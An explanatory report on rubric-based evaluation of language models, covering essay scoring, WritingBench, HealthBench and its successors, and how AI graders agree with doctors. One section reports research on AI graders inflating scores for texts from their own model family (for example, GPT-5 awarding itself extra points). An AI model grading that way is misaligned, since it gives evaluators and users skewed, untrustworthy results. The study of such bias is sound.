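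Pieces with more AI text tended to get lower marks on all three criteria. The AI text may not have lowered the marks, since weaker writers tend to rely on models more. But complexity scores from readability formulas, which measure things like word and sentence length, rose with the share of AI text, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Software that treats long words as a sign of good writing would therefore have favored some of the pieces that the human markers liked least.

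### Which criteria still separate essays?

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) looked at where an AI essay's extra points come from. (This is a different Han from the one behind FABRIC.) Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays in Korean on 16 criteria, worth 100 points in total. Students wrote six of the essays. Four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote the other 24, with instructions to write at elementary, middle or high school level.

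The AI essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' essays 53.44. The difference of 18.35 points breaks down as follows:

| Criterion | AI essays' lead in points |
|---|---|
| Spelling | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria together | +8.53 |
| No needless repetition of words | −0.06 |
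| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

Spelling and register alone account for 44.7% of the difference between the average student and the average model. But they are nearly useless for telling one AI essay from another. Three readers rated 24 AI essays, giving 72 ratings per criterion, and all 72 for spelling and 70 of the 72 for register were the maximum. The four models' average scores for organization were also near the top of the scale, between 8.11 and 9.89 out of 10. Content scores left more room for differences, with averages from 24.56 to 29.17 out of 40.

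The students did best on creativity and natural phrasing, but these were also among the criteria on which the readers disagreed most. Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for the average of the three readers was .821 on the total score, but only .405 on creative content and .231 on natural phrasing. So the criteria that were easiest to apply consistently had nearly stopped distinguishing AI essays, while scores on the criteria where AI essays could still improve depended heavily on the reader.

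Even the students' lead in creativity is uncertain. The readers helped write the rubric after seeing which essays in an earlier batch came from models. While marking the new batch, they recorded a guess about who wrote each essay, and they may have given an essay less credit for originality if they suspected a model wrote it. There were also only two student essays per school level, too few to say much about students in general.

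The rubric also had no criterion for whether an essay suited the assigned age. The AI essays led by 24.75 points at elementary level and by 8.63 at high school level, because the students' marks rose with age and the models' did not rise as much. The readers applied the same standards at every level, so a model told to write at a child's level could earn extra points for writing far better than a child would, instead of being marked down for it.

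An AI grader can also give AI-written essays top scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI grading on more than 1,500 trial exam essays by Estonian students, using a rubric with nine criteria worth 0 to 3 points each. The study also included 20 essays written by GPT-4.1, and 19 of them got the maximum of 27 points, apparently from the study's own GPT grader. That grader was generous to the students too, giving their essays an average of 18.2 compared with 13.95 from human graders, but this still left room for their scores to differ.

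### Writing new criteria for every task

If fixed criteria are too easy for models, one option is to write harder, more specific ones. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models write, does this automatically. It contains 1,239 writing tasks, from legal opinions to continuations of novels, many with source documents attached. For each task, a language model writes five criteria, each with a name, a description and an explanation of what different scores mean. An AI grader then scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion and justifies each score. The final score is the unweighted average.

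If a task asks for a summary of a company's third-quarter results, for example, one criterion could be that the figures match the attached report. A well-written summary with a wrong figure would still meet a general criterion such as "clear and well organized."

To check the grader, five annotators with a background in linguistics compared pairs of texts for 300 of the tasks. They chose the better text or called the pair equal. The table shows how often the AI graders' scores led to the same choice:

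| Criteria | GPT-4o as grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Same criteria for every task | 69% | 65% |
| Same criteria within each field, such as law or education | 40% | 59% |
| New criteria for each task | 79% | 87% |

A smaller grader, which Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 83% with the task-specific criteria.

Oddly, criteria written for each field did worse than general criteria. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks within a field. A criterion designed for contracts may be worse than no special criterion when the task is a speech to parliament. Human experts wrote the general and field-specific criteria, while a model wrote the task-specific ones, so the test changed who wrote the criteria as well as their scope.

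This check is better evidence for the ranking of texts than for the individual marks. The annotators chose between whole texts, so their choices can't show whether a mark of 6 for, say, use of sources was right. The pairs also came from randomly chosen models of very different ability, with average scores from 4.97 to 8.55, so many pairs may have been easy to judge. Wu and colleagues don't report alongside these figures how often the annotators agreed with each other, which would show how much room for improvement 87% leaves.

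Scores can still bunch near the top when criteria are task-specific. On tasks that asked for a particular style, the five proprietary models in the test averaged between 7.9 and 8.5 overall, but between 8.5 and 8.7 on the style criteria, which barely separated them. Wu and colleagues note that the remaining criteria mostly concern content, such as depth and the use of source material, and that strong models tend to score lower there. This fits the Korean results, where content scores were further from the maximum than form scores. The models that wrote these texts all date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones probably score closer to the maximum on content.

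### AI graders that favor their own family

The trained WritingBench grader is a Qwen model, and it scored Qwen-Max highest of the five proprietary models. Qwen-Max may be the better writer, but AI graders are also known to favor text written by themselves or by models of the same family, a tendency called self-preference. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that language models used to score essays tend to rate GPT's text above human text. GPT-4 also gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text in which a language model can easily predict the next word.

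A high mark for one's own text isn't bias if the text deserves it. To separate the two, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes/no criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". They counted only the criteria that a text had failed and asked how often the grader wrongly marked them as met:

self-preference ratio = error rate on the grader's own texts ÷ average error rate on texts by unrelated models

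If a grader passes 12% of the criteria that its own texts fail and 8% of those that unrelated models' texts fail, the ratio is 1.5. A grader that is equally lenient to both groups of texts has a ratio of 1.

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write and grade. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, 11 of the 12 had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. On a set of programming problems most were significant. They also used HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, and took the majority vote of five AI graders from different families as the standard. The last column gives the extra points that each grader awarded itself there, out of 100, after allowing for its general leniency:

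| Grader | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, programming | Ratio, HealthBench | Extra points for itself, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because its verdicts on the programs were 97% correct and a ratio can become very large when both error rates are small. The bonus of 4.6 points on HealthBench matters more in practice, because it could change the order of closely matched models. Three of the graders in the table (Claude, Qwen and Llama) were also part of the panel that set the standard, so their bias looks smaller than it is.

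Pombal and colleagues tested whether yes/no criteria reduce self-preference, using IFEval and the nine open-weight models. Self-preference was clearly milder with yes/no criteria than when the grader chose between its own text and another model's, shown together. But it was about the same when the grader gave one score for the whole list. That score was the fraction of criteria met, so the grader still had all the criteria in front of it, and the test doesn't show how yes/no criteria compare with a free overall impression.

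Self-preference was slightly stronger when graders received the criteria one at a time, a method meant to prevent the halo effect, than when they received them all together. Pombal and colleagues suggest a narrow question may make it easier for a grader to explain away a failure in its own text.

On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for topics such as communication, and relatively weak for following instructions. If the same holds for essays, an AI grader's own taste may have the most influence on the criteria with the most room for improvement, such as creativity and natural phrasing. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced self-preference on IFEval but did not remove it.

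None of these experiments used essays. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) offers a closer comparison with human markers. An AI grader and human raters used the same criteria to score feedback written by teaching assistants and by a language model. The AI grader scored the model's feedback higher than the humans did and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. It scored the assistants especially harshly on their guidance and on how well they acknowledged the student's work.

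The same test would be worth running on the Estonian exam, where a grader from the same model family apparently gave GPT-4.1 its 19 perfect scores. If human examiners also gave those essays 27, the rubric would be too easy for the model. If they gave them 22, the grader would be causing much of the problem, and a harder rubric alone would not fix it.

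## How does HealthBench turn doctors' judgment into criteria?

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well language models answer questions about health. It consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a health professional. The model being tested writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks that reply against yes/no criteria that doctors wrote for the conversation. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation.

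### How doctors wrote the criteria

The 262 doctors came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Most of the conversations are synthetic, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench. Doctors listed situations for a health chatbot to handle, and a language model turned them into conversations. The developers filtered these conversations for relevance, realism and consistency before doctors wrote any criteria.

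Every conversation belongs to one of seven themes:

| Theme | What a good reply has to get right |
|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | Whether the user needs urgent care |
| Context-seeking | Which missing details to ask about |
| Global health | Local diseases, resources and practice |
| Health data tasks | Accurate work with notes and records |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Wording that suits a patient or a professional |
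| Responding under uncertainty | Honesty about what is not known |
| Response depth | The right amount of detail |

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes, according to the quality it measures: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following. The theme describes the situation, so a conversation about an emergency can have criteria on several axes.

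To write a criterion, a doctor describes something that a reply could contain and gives it between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. Suppose a user writes that one side of their father's face has drooped since breakfast and he keeps dropping his cup, and asks whether to let him sleep it off. The model replies: "Call an ambulance now, because this could be a stroke. Give him an aspirin while you wait." An invented set of criteria for this conversation might look like this:

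| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to call emergency services immediately | +10 | met |
| Advice to note when the father was last well | +7 | not met |
| An explanation that this could be a stroke | +5 | met |
| Advice to give aspirin before a scan | −8 | met |

The last criterion carries a heavy penalty because aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain, and only a scan can rule out such bleeding.

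### From verdicts to a score

The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. (Its verdicts match doctors' verdicts about as often as doctors' verdicts match each other, which the next section examines.) The verdicts then go into the weighted sum from the first section:

(10 + 5 − 8) ÷ (10 + 7 + 5) = 7 ÷ 22 = 0.32

Without the sentence about aspirin, the reply would have scored 15 ÷ 22, or 0.68.

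A reply can also score below zero. If the model had only recommended aspirin, its score would have been −8 ÷ 22, or −0.36. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single conversations and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a later medical test, uses almost the same formula but raises every negative score to zero before averaging, so a harmful reply lowers the average no more than a useless one. If a model scores 0.60 on one conversation and −0.36 on another, its average is 0.12 under HealthBench's rule and 0.30 under LiveMedBench's.

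HealthBench's rule still lets good points make up for bad ones. The reply that recommended aspirin could kill the father, yet it scores 7 ÷ 22, the same as an inadequate reply that only advised noting when he was last well. *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls this compensatory scoring. Its own test, built on Chinese clinical cases, instead sets a threshold, so an answer has to cover enough of the criteria together.

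### The Consensus and Hard subsets

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, so it is hard to see how a model handles the same demand in different situations. The Consensus subset instead uses 34 criteria that recur across 3,671 conversations. Several doctors validated each criterion. The criteria cover important behaviors, such as sending a user to emergency care.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines what these criteria require. Some share the same text, so there are only 30 different wordings. Three AI models sorted their requirements into facts, procedures and norms (judgments about what is appropriate). By majority vote, 70% were norms. The models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain, but much of the subset clearly depends on judgment as well as medical knowledge.

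The Hard subset contains 1,000 conversations that the developers chose for their difficulty. Frontier models at the time scored no more than about 32% on it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports 51.5% for a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER that is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. NAVER trained the model partly on rubric scores, and the result isn't corrected for long replies, so the two scores aren't quite comparable.

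The full HealthBench test may be becoming less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI tests, describes an independent rerun of eight candidate tests on the same eight models. The index left out HealthBench because the models' scores on it were too close together, but kept its successor, HealthBench Professional.

### Doctors' answers to the same questions

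Doctors also wrote replies to some of the HealthBench conversations, under three conditions. One group worked without AI help, and its replies scored well below the models' replies. A second group saw replies by OpenAI models from September 2024 and could edit or replace them. Their replies were better than both the models' and those of the doctors without help. A third group saw replies by models from April 2025 and did not improve on them.

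The second result is a good sign that doctors could spot and fix weaknesses in the older models' replies. The third is harder to interpret because the newer replies may have left little to correct, or doctors may have made changes that the criteria did not reward.

In the comparison, doctors also had to answer a stranger in one long written message, which they rarely do at work. In the stroke example, a doctor who wrote only "Call an ambulance now" would score 10 ÷ 22, or 0.45, though the son or daughter would know exactly what to do. In a clinic, the doctor could also examine the patient, ask another question, order a scan and check the next day whether the treatment was working. The scores don't measure any of this, and no patient acted on the replies. So the result is evidence about written answers, but it can't show that a patient would be better off with a chatbot than with a doctor.

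### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' work instead of the general public's questions. Its conversations come from doctors using a chatbot for real tasks or deliberately trying to make it fail. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, the developers chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. Of the chosen tasks, 256 concern diagnosis and treatment, 142 writing and documentation, and 78 medical research.

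At least three doctors worked on each task. The first held the conversation, wrote the criteria and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 7. Another reviewed the task for realism, difficulty and the quality of its criteria. In a final round, doctors resolved any ambiguities and confirmed that the criteria were clinically accurate. Each criterion was therefore checked more thoroughly than a single author could manage, though the checks still rely on expert opinion.

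The selection made difficult tasks about 3.5 times as common as they were among the candidates, and about a third of the final set came from attempts to make the chatbot fail. A score of 45 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean that a model answers half of clinicians' everyday questions poorly. The ratings also measured difficulty for OpenAI's own models, so the test may cover their weak spots more than those of other developers' models.

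HealthBench Professional uses a newer grader, GPT-5.4, and corrects for length. A long reply can meet more criteria just because it says more, so HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000. A reply of 4,000 characters loses 5.9 points. In one test that OpenMFM reports, raising a model's verbosity from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points. The deduction for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, which cancels almost all of that gain. However, the correction deducts as much for a necessary warning as for padding of the same length.

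For this test, the developers gave doctors better conditions. Each task went to a doctor in a suitable specialty, who had unlimited time and could use the internet and medical databases but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI released the test alongside that product, a free chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States. The scores were:

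| Task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment | 51.0 | about 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4, so the middle column shows how the model performs without the rest of the product. In documentation, the model alone scored only 2.5 points more than the doctors, while the product scored 32 points more, so most of the product's lead must come from what OpenAI added to the model. In diagnosis and treatment, the additions made no visible difference. On difficult tasks from ordinary use, excluding attempts to make the chatbot fail, the doctors and the product were statistically tied.

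Another problem with the comparison is that GPT-5.4 graded replies from a product built on GPT-5.4. As the previous section described, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points on the original HealthBench. They measured this against other models, not doctors, and GPT-5.4 may behave differently. But a bias of that size would remove over half of the 8.3-point lead in diagnosis and treatment, though it would barely affect the lead in documentation.

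### Current scores, with and without the correction

OpenAI now corrects its scores on the original HealthBench for length as well. LLMReference's *HealthBench* leaderboard takes its GPT-5.6 figures from OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Vellum, a software company, lists the corrected results for HealthBench Professional in its account of the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra. The table also includes NAVER's own result for KMed-31B.

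| Test | Model | Score | Corrected for length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 (preview) | 55.6 | no |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 (preview) | 57.0 | yes |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | yes |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | yes |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | yes |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | yes |
| HealthBench Professional | KMed-31B | 59.2 | no |

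GPT-5.6 gained 1.4 points from the correction because its replies were short, averaging 1,764 characters. So the correction can raise scores for short replies as well as lower them for long ones. But the two tests can't be using the same settings, because at HealthBench Professional's rate, averaging 236 characters under 2,000 would add at most 0.7 points.

KMed-31B's score looks close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only Sol's is corrected for length. If KMed-31B's replies averaged 4,000 characters, the correction would lower its score to 53.3. Fable 5.1 scored 4.3 points lower than the older Fable 5, but we can't tell from the corrected score alone whether its replies were worse or just longer. About 1,500 extra characters per reply would be enough to explain the whole drop.

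An overall score also hides differences between kinds of work. *InclusionMed* ranks 22 models on its final set of tests. On HealthBench Professional, the top ten models in that ranking all did better on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. They also tended to do worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessing and diagnosing patients. A hospital that wants help with letters to patients would need to look at different parts of the result than one that wants advice on treatment.

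### The objection to expert opinion

Medicine ranks evidence by strength, with systematic reviews and good trials near the top and expert opinion near the bottom. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion. One doctor's habits, or the usual practice in one region, can become the standard for every model.

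Their main concern is poorer countries, particularly those in Africa. HealthBench has few cases of neglected tropical diseases, and its criteria may not match local guidelines. For instance, advice to rest and wait for a fever to pass could be reasonable in Norway but dangerous where malaria is common. A doctor who has only practiced in Norway might not think to write a criterion about this.

Mutisya and colleagues propose tying each criterion to a specific version of a clinical practice guideline and giving more weight to criteria with better evidence. They would also allow exceptions where the local context calls for them. The link to a guideline would let anyone see why a criterion is there and find the criteria that need revision when the guideline is updated.

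### Criteria from a guideline

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, built a similar test for one disease. (This is not the Chen of the rubric survey in the first section.) They started with the guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers. They then added the papers the guideline cites, the papers those cite, and the papers cited by that second group.

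For each question, an AI agent specifies the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome. It then searches the fixed collection, starting with guidelines, then systematic reviews, randomized trials and weaker studies. It writes an answer from the results, extracts the criteria and records the source of each. The 92 published questions have 1,691 criteria in total.

Positive criteria are rated must-have, should-have or nice-to-have. Negative criteria range from errors that don't affect the recommendation, through inferior treatment, to dangerous advice. Three AI models from different developers vote on every criterion. The software then adds up the points much as HealthBench does, except that any dangerous advice reduces the whole answer's score to zero. Under that rule, the reply that recommended aspirin for a possible stroke would get 0 instead of 0.32.

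GPT-5 averaged 0.72 on questions about facts in the guideline and 0.45 on questions where the evidence is thin or conflicting. One of the latter is how to manage a particular kind of lung nodule during pregnancy, for which no guideline makes a direct recommendation. The 0.45 average is rough because it comes from only seven questions.

These questions also show the limits of using guidelines. When the agent finds too little evidence, it broadens its search to other patient groups or related treatments and bases its criteria on those. That may be sensible, but the guideline no longer fully supports the resulting criteria. Guidelines support criteria best on questions with a settled answer, where doctors would probably write similar criteria anyway.

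Chen and colleagues also criticize HealthBench for letting doctors assign points without a clear rationale. GAPS is more consistent, since every criterion in a tier belongs to the same category of importance. But someone still had to decide how many points a must-have is worth compared with a nice-to-have, because lung cancer guidelines don't specify this. The group tested the system's verdicts against those of five senior clinicians and found 90% agreement, which supports the grading more than the choice of weights.

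### Criteria from a doctor's reply

LiveMedBench takes its criteria from answers doctors have already given. Each week its software collects new cases from four online medical communities, in English and Chinese, and keeps those with a reply from a verified doctor. A language model separates each discussion into the patient's story, the question and the doctor's advice. A second model compares the advice with guidelines and published research, and throws out the whole case if the evidence contradicts any of the advice.

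Another model then converts the remaining advice into criteria. If the doctor had identified norovirus, one criterion would add points for naming norovirus as the likely cause, and another would subtract points for recommending antibiotics, which don't work on viruses. The same model assigns each criterion between −10 and +10 points, as in HealthBench. Yan and colleagues had collected 2,756 cases by early 2026, with an average of six criteria each. GPT-5.2 scored highest of 38 models, at 39.2%.

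This method takes little enough work to repeat every week, so it can test models on cases too new to have been in their training data. HealthBench lacks this advantage. Yan and colleagues found that 84% of the models did worse on cases from after their training data ended. They suspect that some models had seen the older cases, though the newer ones may also have required more recent medical knowledge.

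The weakness of this method is that the criteria depend on one doctor's reply. A doctor answering questions online may leave out something important, and then no criterion will cover it. The evidence check catches wrong advice but doesn't fill such gaps. A model that suggests a different but equally good treatment will also get no credit for it. A doctor writing criteria for HealthBench can at least think about what an ideal reply would include.

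### How strong is the objection?

HealthBench's developers don't appear to have replied directly to Mutisya and colleagues. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called grading against criteria written by doctors a very good way to evaluate replies, but he was comparing HealthBench with older multiple-choice tests, not with criteria from guidelines.

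Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion doctors were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in their disagreement. If vague or idiosyncratic criteria were a major cause of disagreement, that share should be much larger. This is indirect evidence that better criteria might do little to make doctors agree.

This doesn't answer the objection. All 34 criteria in that analysis came from expert consensus, so it can't show what would happen with criteria from guidelines. And Mutisya and colleagues worry mainly about criteria that are wrong for some patients. Doctors with similar training could all agree on a criterion that is out of date, or that suits only the countries where they work.

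The objection is strongest for criteria about facts, such as a dose, a drug interaction or the symptoms that call for a scan. Doctors may well have had a guideline in mind when they wrote these, and a reference beside each would let others check it. The objection is much weaker for the many criteria about what is appropriate. A guideline can cover when a child with a fever needs to go to hospital, but it seldom covers how much detail to give a frightened parent or which question to ask first.

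## Do AI graders agree with doctors, and do doctors agree with each other?

HealthBench tested whether GPT-4.1 could stand in for doctors as a grader by comparing its verdicts with doctors' verdicts on a large sample of replies. At least two doctors judged each reply by the same criterion, taken from the 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. Its agreement with doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, as did doctors' agreement with each other. On this evidence, GPT-4.1 is about as reliable a grader as another doctor would be.

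Those percentages look more like macro F1 scores, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between doctors, depending on the theme. They probably aren't simple shares of matching verdicts, because Borgohain and Mariathas found in the same data that doctors were unanimous on 77.5% of cases, which is higher than any of those percentages. The difference matters because 77% of the doctors' verdicts were "met", which makes a simple share of matches easy to inflate.

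### Matching a divided standard

When two doctors disagree, any verdict the grader gives will match one of them and contradict the other. This limits how high the grader can score. We can estimate the limit from two figures, the 77% of verdicts that were "met" and the 22.5% of cases on which doctors disagreed, if we assume exactly two doctors per case:

| Who or what judges | Macro F1 against a doctor |
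|---|---|
| A grader that always returns "met" | 0.44 (estimate) |
| Another doctor | 0.68 (estimate) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (measured) |
| A grader that is right whenever the two doctors agree | 0.80 to 0.86 (estimate) |

The range in the last row depends on what the grader does with the cases that divide the doctors.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mostly reflects the doctors' disagreement rather than a weakness of the model. The estimate only partly supports this, because disagreement lowers the ceiling to somewhere above 0.80, so GPT-4.1 must also have misjudged some cases on which the doctors agreed. Even when a doctor and an AI grader have the same macro F1, the doctor may differ from colleagues mainly on borderline replies, while the grader also misjudges a few clear ones. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend reporting results separately for cases with and without disagreement,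 which would show how often this happens.

Other comparisons put AI graders a little below doctors, or level with them on some tasks only. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, includes a check on 52 of the original English conversations. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the doctors, whose agreement with each other was 0.728. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares eight AI graders with doctors on five sets of clinical cases. These are the results for the best grader on each:

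| Cases | Best grader | Agreement with doctors | Agreement between doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency room | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| *NEJM* case conferences | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Grey Matters management cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

No grader matched the doctors on all five. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with doctors only 28% to 30% of the time, so a good result on one kind of case does not reliably predict a good result on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) similarly recommends checking a grader against doctors separately for each criterion, based on a test by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

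*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports much higher agreement. GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.37% of 3,864 criteria, but that figure isn't corrected for chance, and all the replies came from one model.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas had 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors to work with. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then fitted a statistical model that divides the variance, a measure of how much the verdicts differ, into three parts:

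| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Doctor | 2.4% | Some doctors are more lenient than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

Differences between doctors explain a small share of the variation in verdicts, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often they mark a criterion as met. Leaving out the verdicts of seven unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so removing harsh and lenient markers would do very little to reduce disagreement.

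Most of the remaining disagreement comes from doctors who are about equally strict but differ over particular replies. One doctor might accept "see someone soon" as adequate advice for a swollen leg but reject it for a child's rash, while a colleague does the opposite.

The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between doctors, though. The model has no separate term for the quality of a reply, so if both doctors pass a good reply and fail a bad one, that difference also ends up in the remainder. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the remainder reflects real differences between replies. The remainder is 0.148, while the variance between two verdicts on the same case averages half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11.

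Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for what predicts which cases doctors disagree on. The criterion explained little of the disagreement. Disagreement ranged from 19% to 30% between themes and was highest for context-seeking. It didn't differ significantly between any two of the 26 medical specialties the questions covered. Doctors didn't disagree less on questions in their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases they judged. A model given the full text of the conversation, reply and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

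### Missing context matters more than medical ambiguity

The best clue came from a separate exercise in which doctors had labeled some of the conversations. The labels distinguish uncertainty that more information could remove, for example when a detail is missing or the question is unclear, from uncertainty in medicine itself.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
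| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. They are 0.39 (0.28 ÷ 0.72) when context is missing and 0.15 (0.132 ÷ 0.868) when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. For medical ambiguity the ratio is 1.01, so the odds are almost the same as with no uncertainty.

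Doctors may grade the same reply differently when the question leaves out details about the patient. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain but doesn't give an age or list any other medicines. One doctor may picture a healthy 30-year-old and pass a reply that says yes, while another may picture a 75-year-old on blood thinners and fail it. When the evidence itself is mixed, doctors may be more likely to agree, because both may know it's mixed and expect the reply to explain this.

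However, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The conversations with missing context may also differ from the others in topic, length or the criteria that apply to them. A better test would have doctors judge replies to the same question with and without the missing details. If disagreement fell by half, test makers could get more consistent verdicts simply by adding those details.

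AI graders may also have difficulty with such cases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether 50 replies handled missing information appropriately. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47). All four AI graders passed more replies than the stricter clinician did. A majority vote of the four would also have been more lenient than that clinician, however well the graders agreed with each other.

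### What two doctors per case can't show

Exactly two doctors gave a verdict in 94.1% of the cases. If they disagree, there is no majority, and we can't tell which verdict most doctors would support.

Two verdicts per case are also too few to show how contested each case is. If 87% of all doctors would mark a criterion as met, two doctors picked at random will disagree 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 23% of the time. So the overall rate of 22.5% could mean that nearly every case has a small minority of dissenters, in which case a grader that follows the majority would be a good stand-in for doctors. It could also mean that doctors split evenly on 45% of cases and all agree on the rest, in which case almost half the verdicts would have no right answer. Having ten doctors judge each of a few hundred cases would be enough to distinguish the two.

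No doctor judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual doctors changing their judgments from one day to the next. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If doctors are nearly as inconsistent when judging chatbot replies, improving the criteria or the conversations would not remove that part of the disagreement.

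### Changing the grader

Farrow and colleagues had three AI graders score the same 2,039 pairs of HealthBench replies. Each pair was a reply and a copy with one medical error inserted (a later section covers which errors the criteria miss). The graders worked separately and judged one criterion at a time.

| Grader | Original scored higher | Tie | Copy with error scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
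| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

Any two of the three graders agreed on whether the original scored higher, the copy scored higher or the two tied for only 51% to 59% of pairs, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.32. All three agreed on 37.7% of pairs. Their paired AUROCs, which average over all the pairs, were much closer together, although the difference between GPT-4.1 and Gemini was statistically significant.

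On single criteria, the graders agreed far more often, 85% to 90% of the time. But a HealthBench reply in this sample had about 12 criteria. If two graders agree on each criterion 87% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all 12 for only 0.87¹² = 19% of replies. One different verdict is enough to turn a tie into a win or a loss. In most disagreements over pairs, one grader had a tie and the other had a winner. In only a few, the graders preferred opposite replies.

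Some of the instability occurs even when the grader stays the same. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade 1,921 similar pairs on another day with the same settings, it gave the same result for 86.9% of them. The overall paired AUROC barely changed, from 0.594 to 0.598.

The graders agreed with each other less on generic criteria that many questions share (71% to 82%) than on criteria written for one question (88% to 91%). HealthBench's check covered only the generic consensus criteria, so the macro F1 of 0.709 may understate how well GPT-4.1 grades the question-specific ones. But graders that agree with each other may still disagree with doctors.

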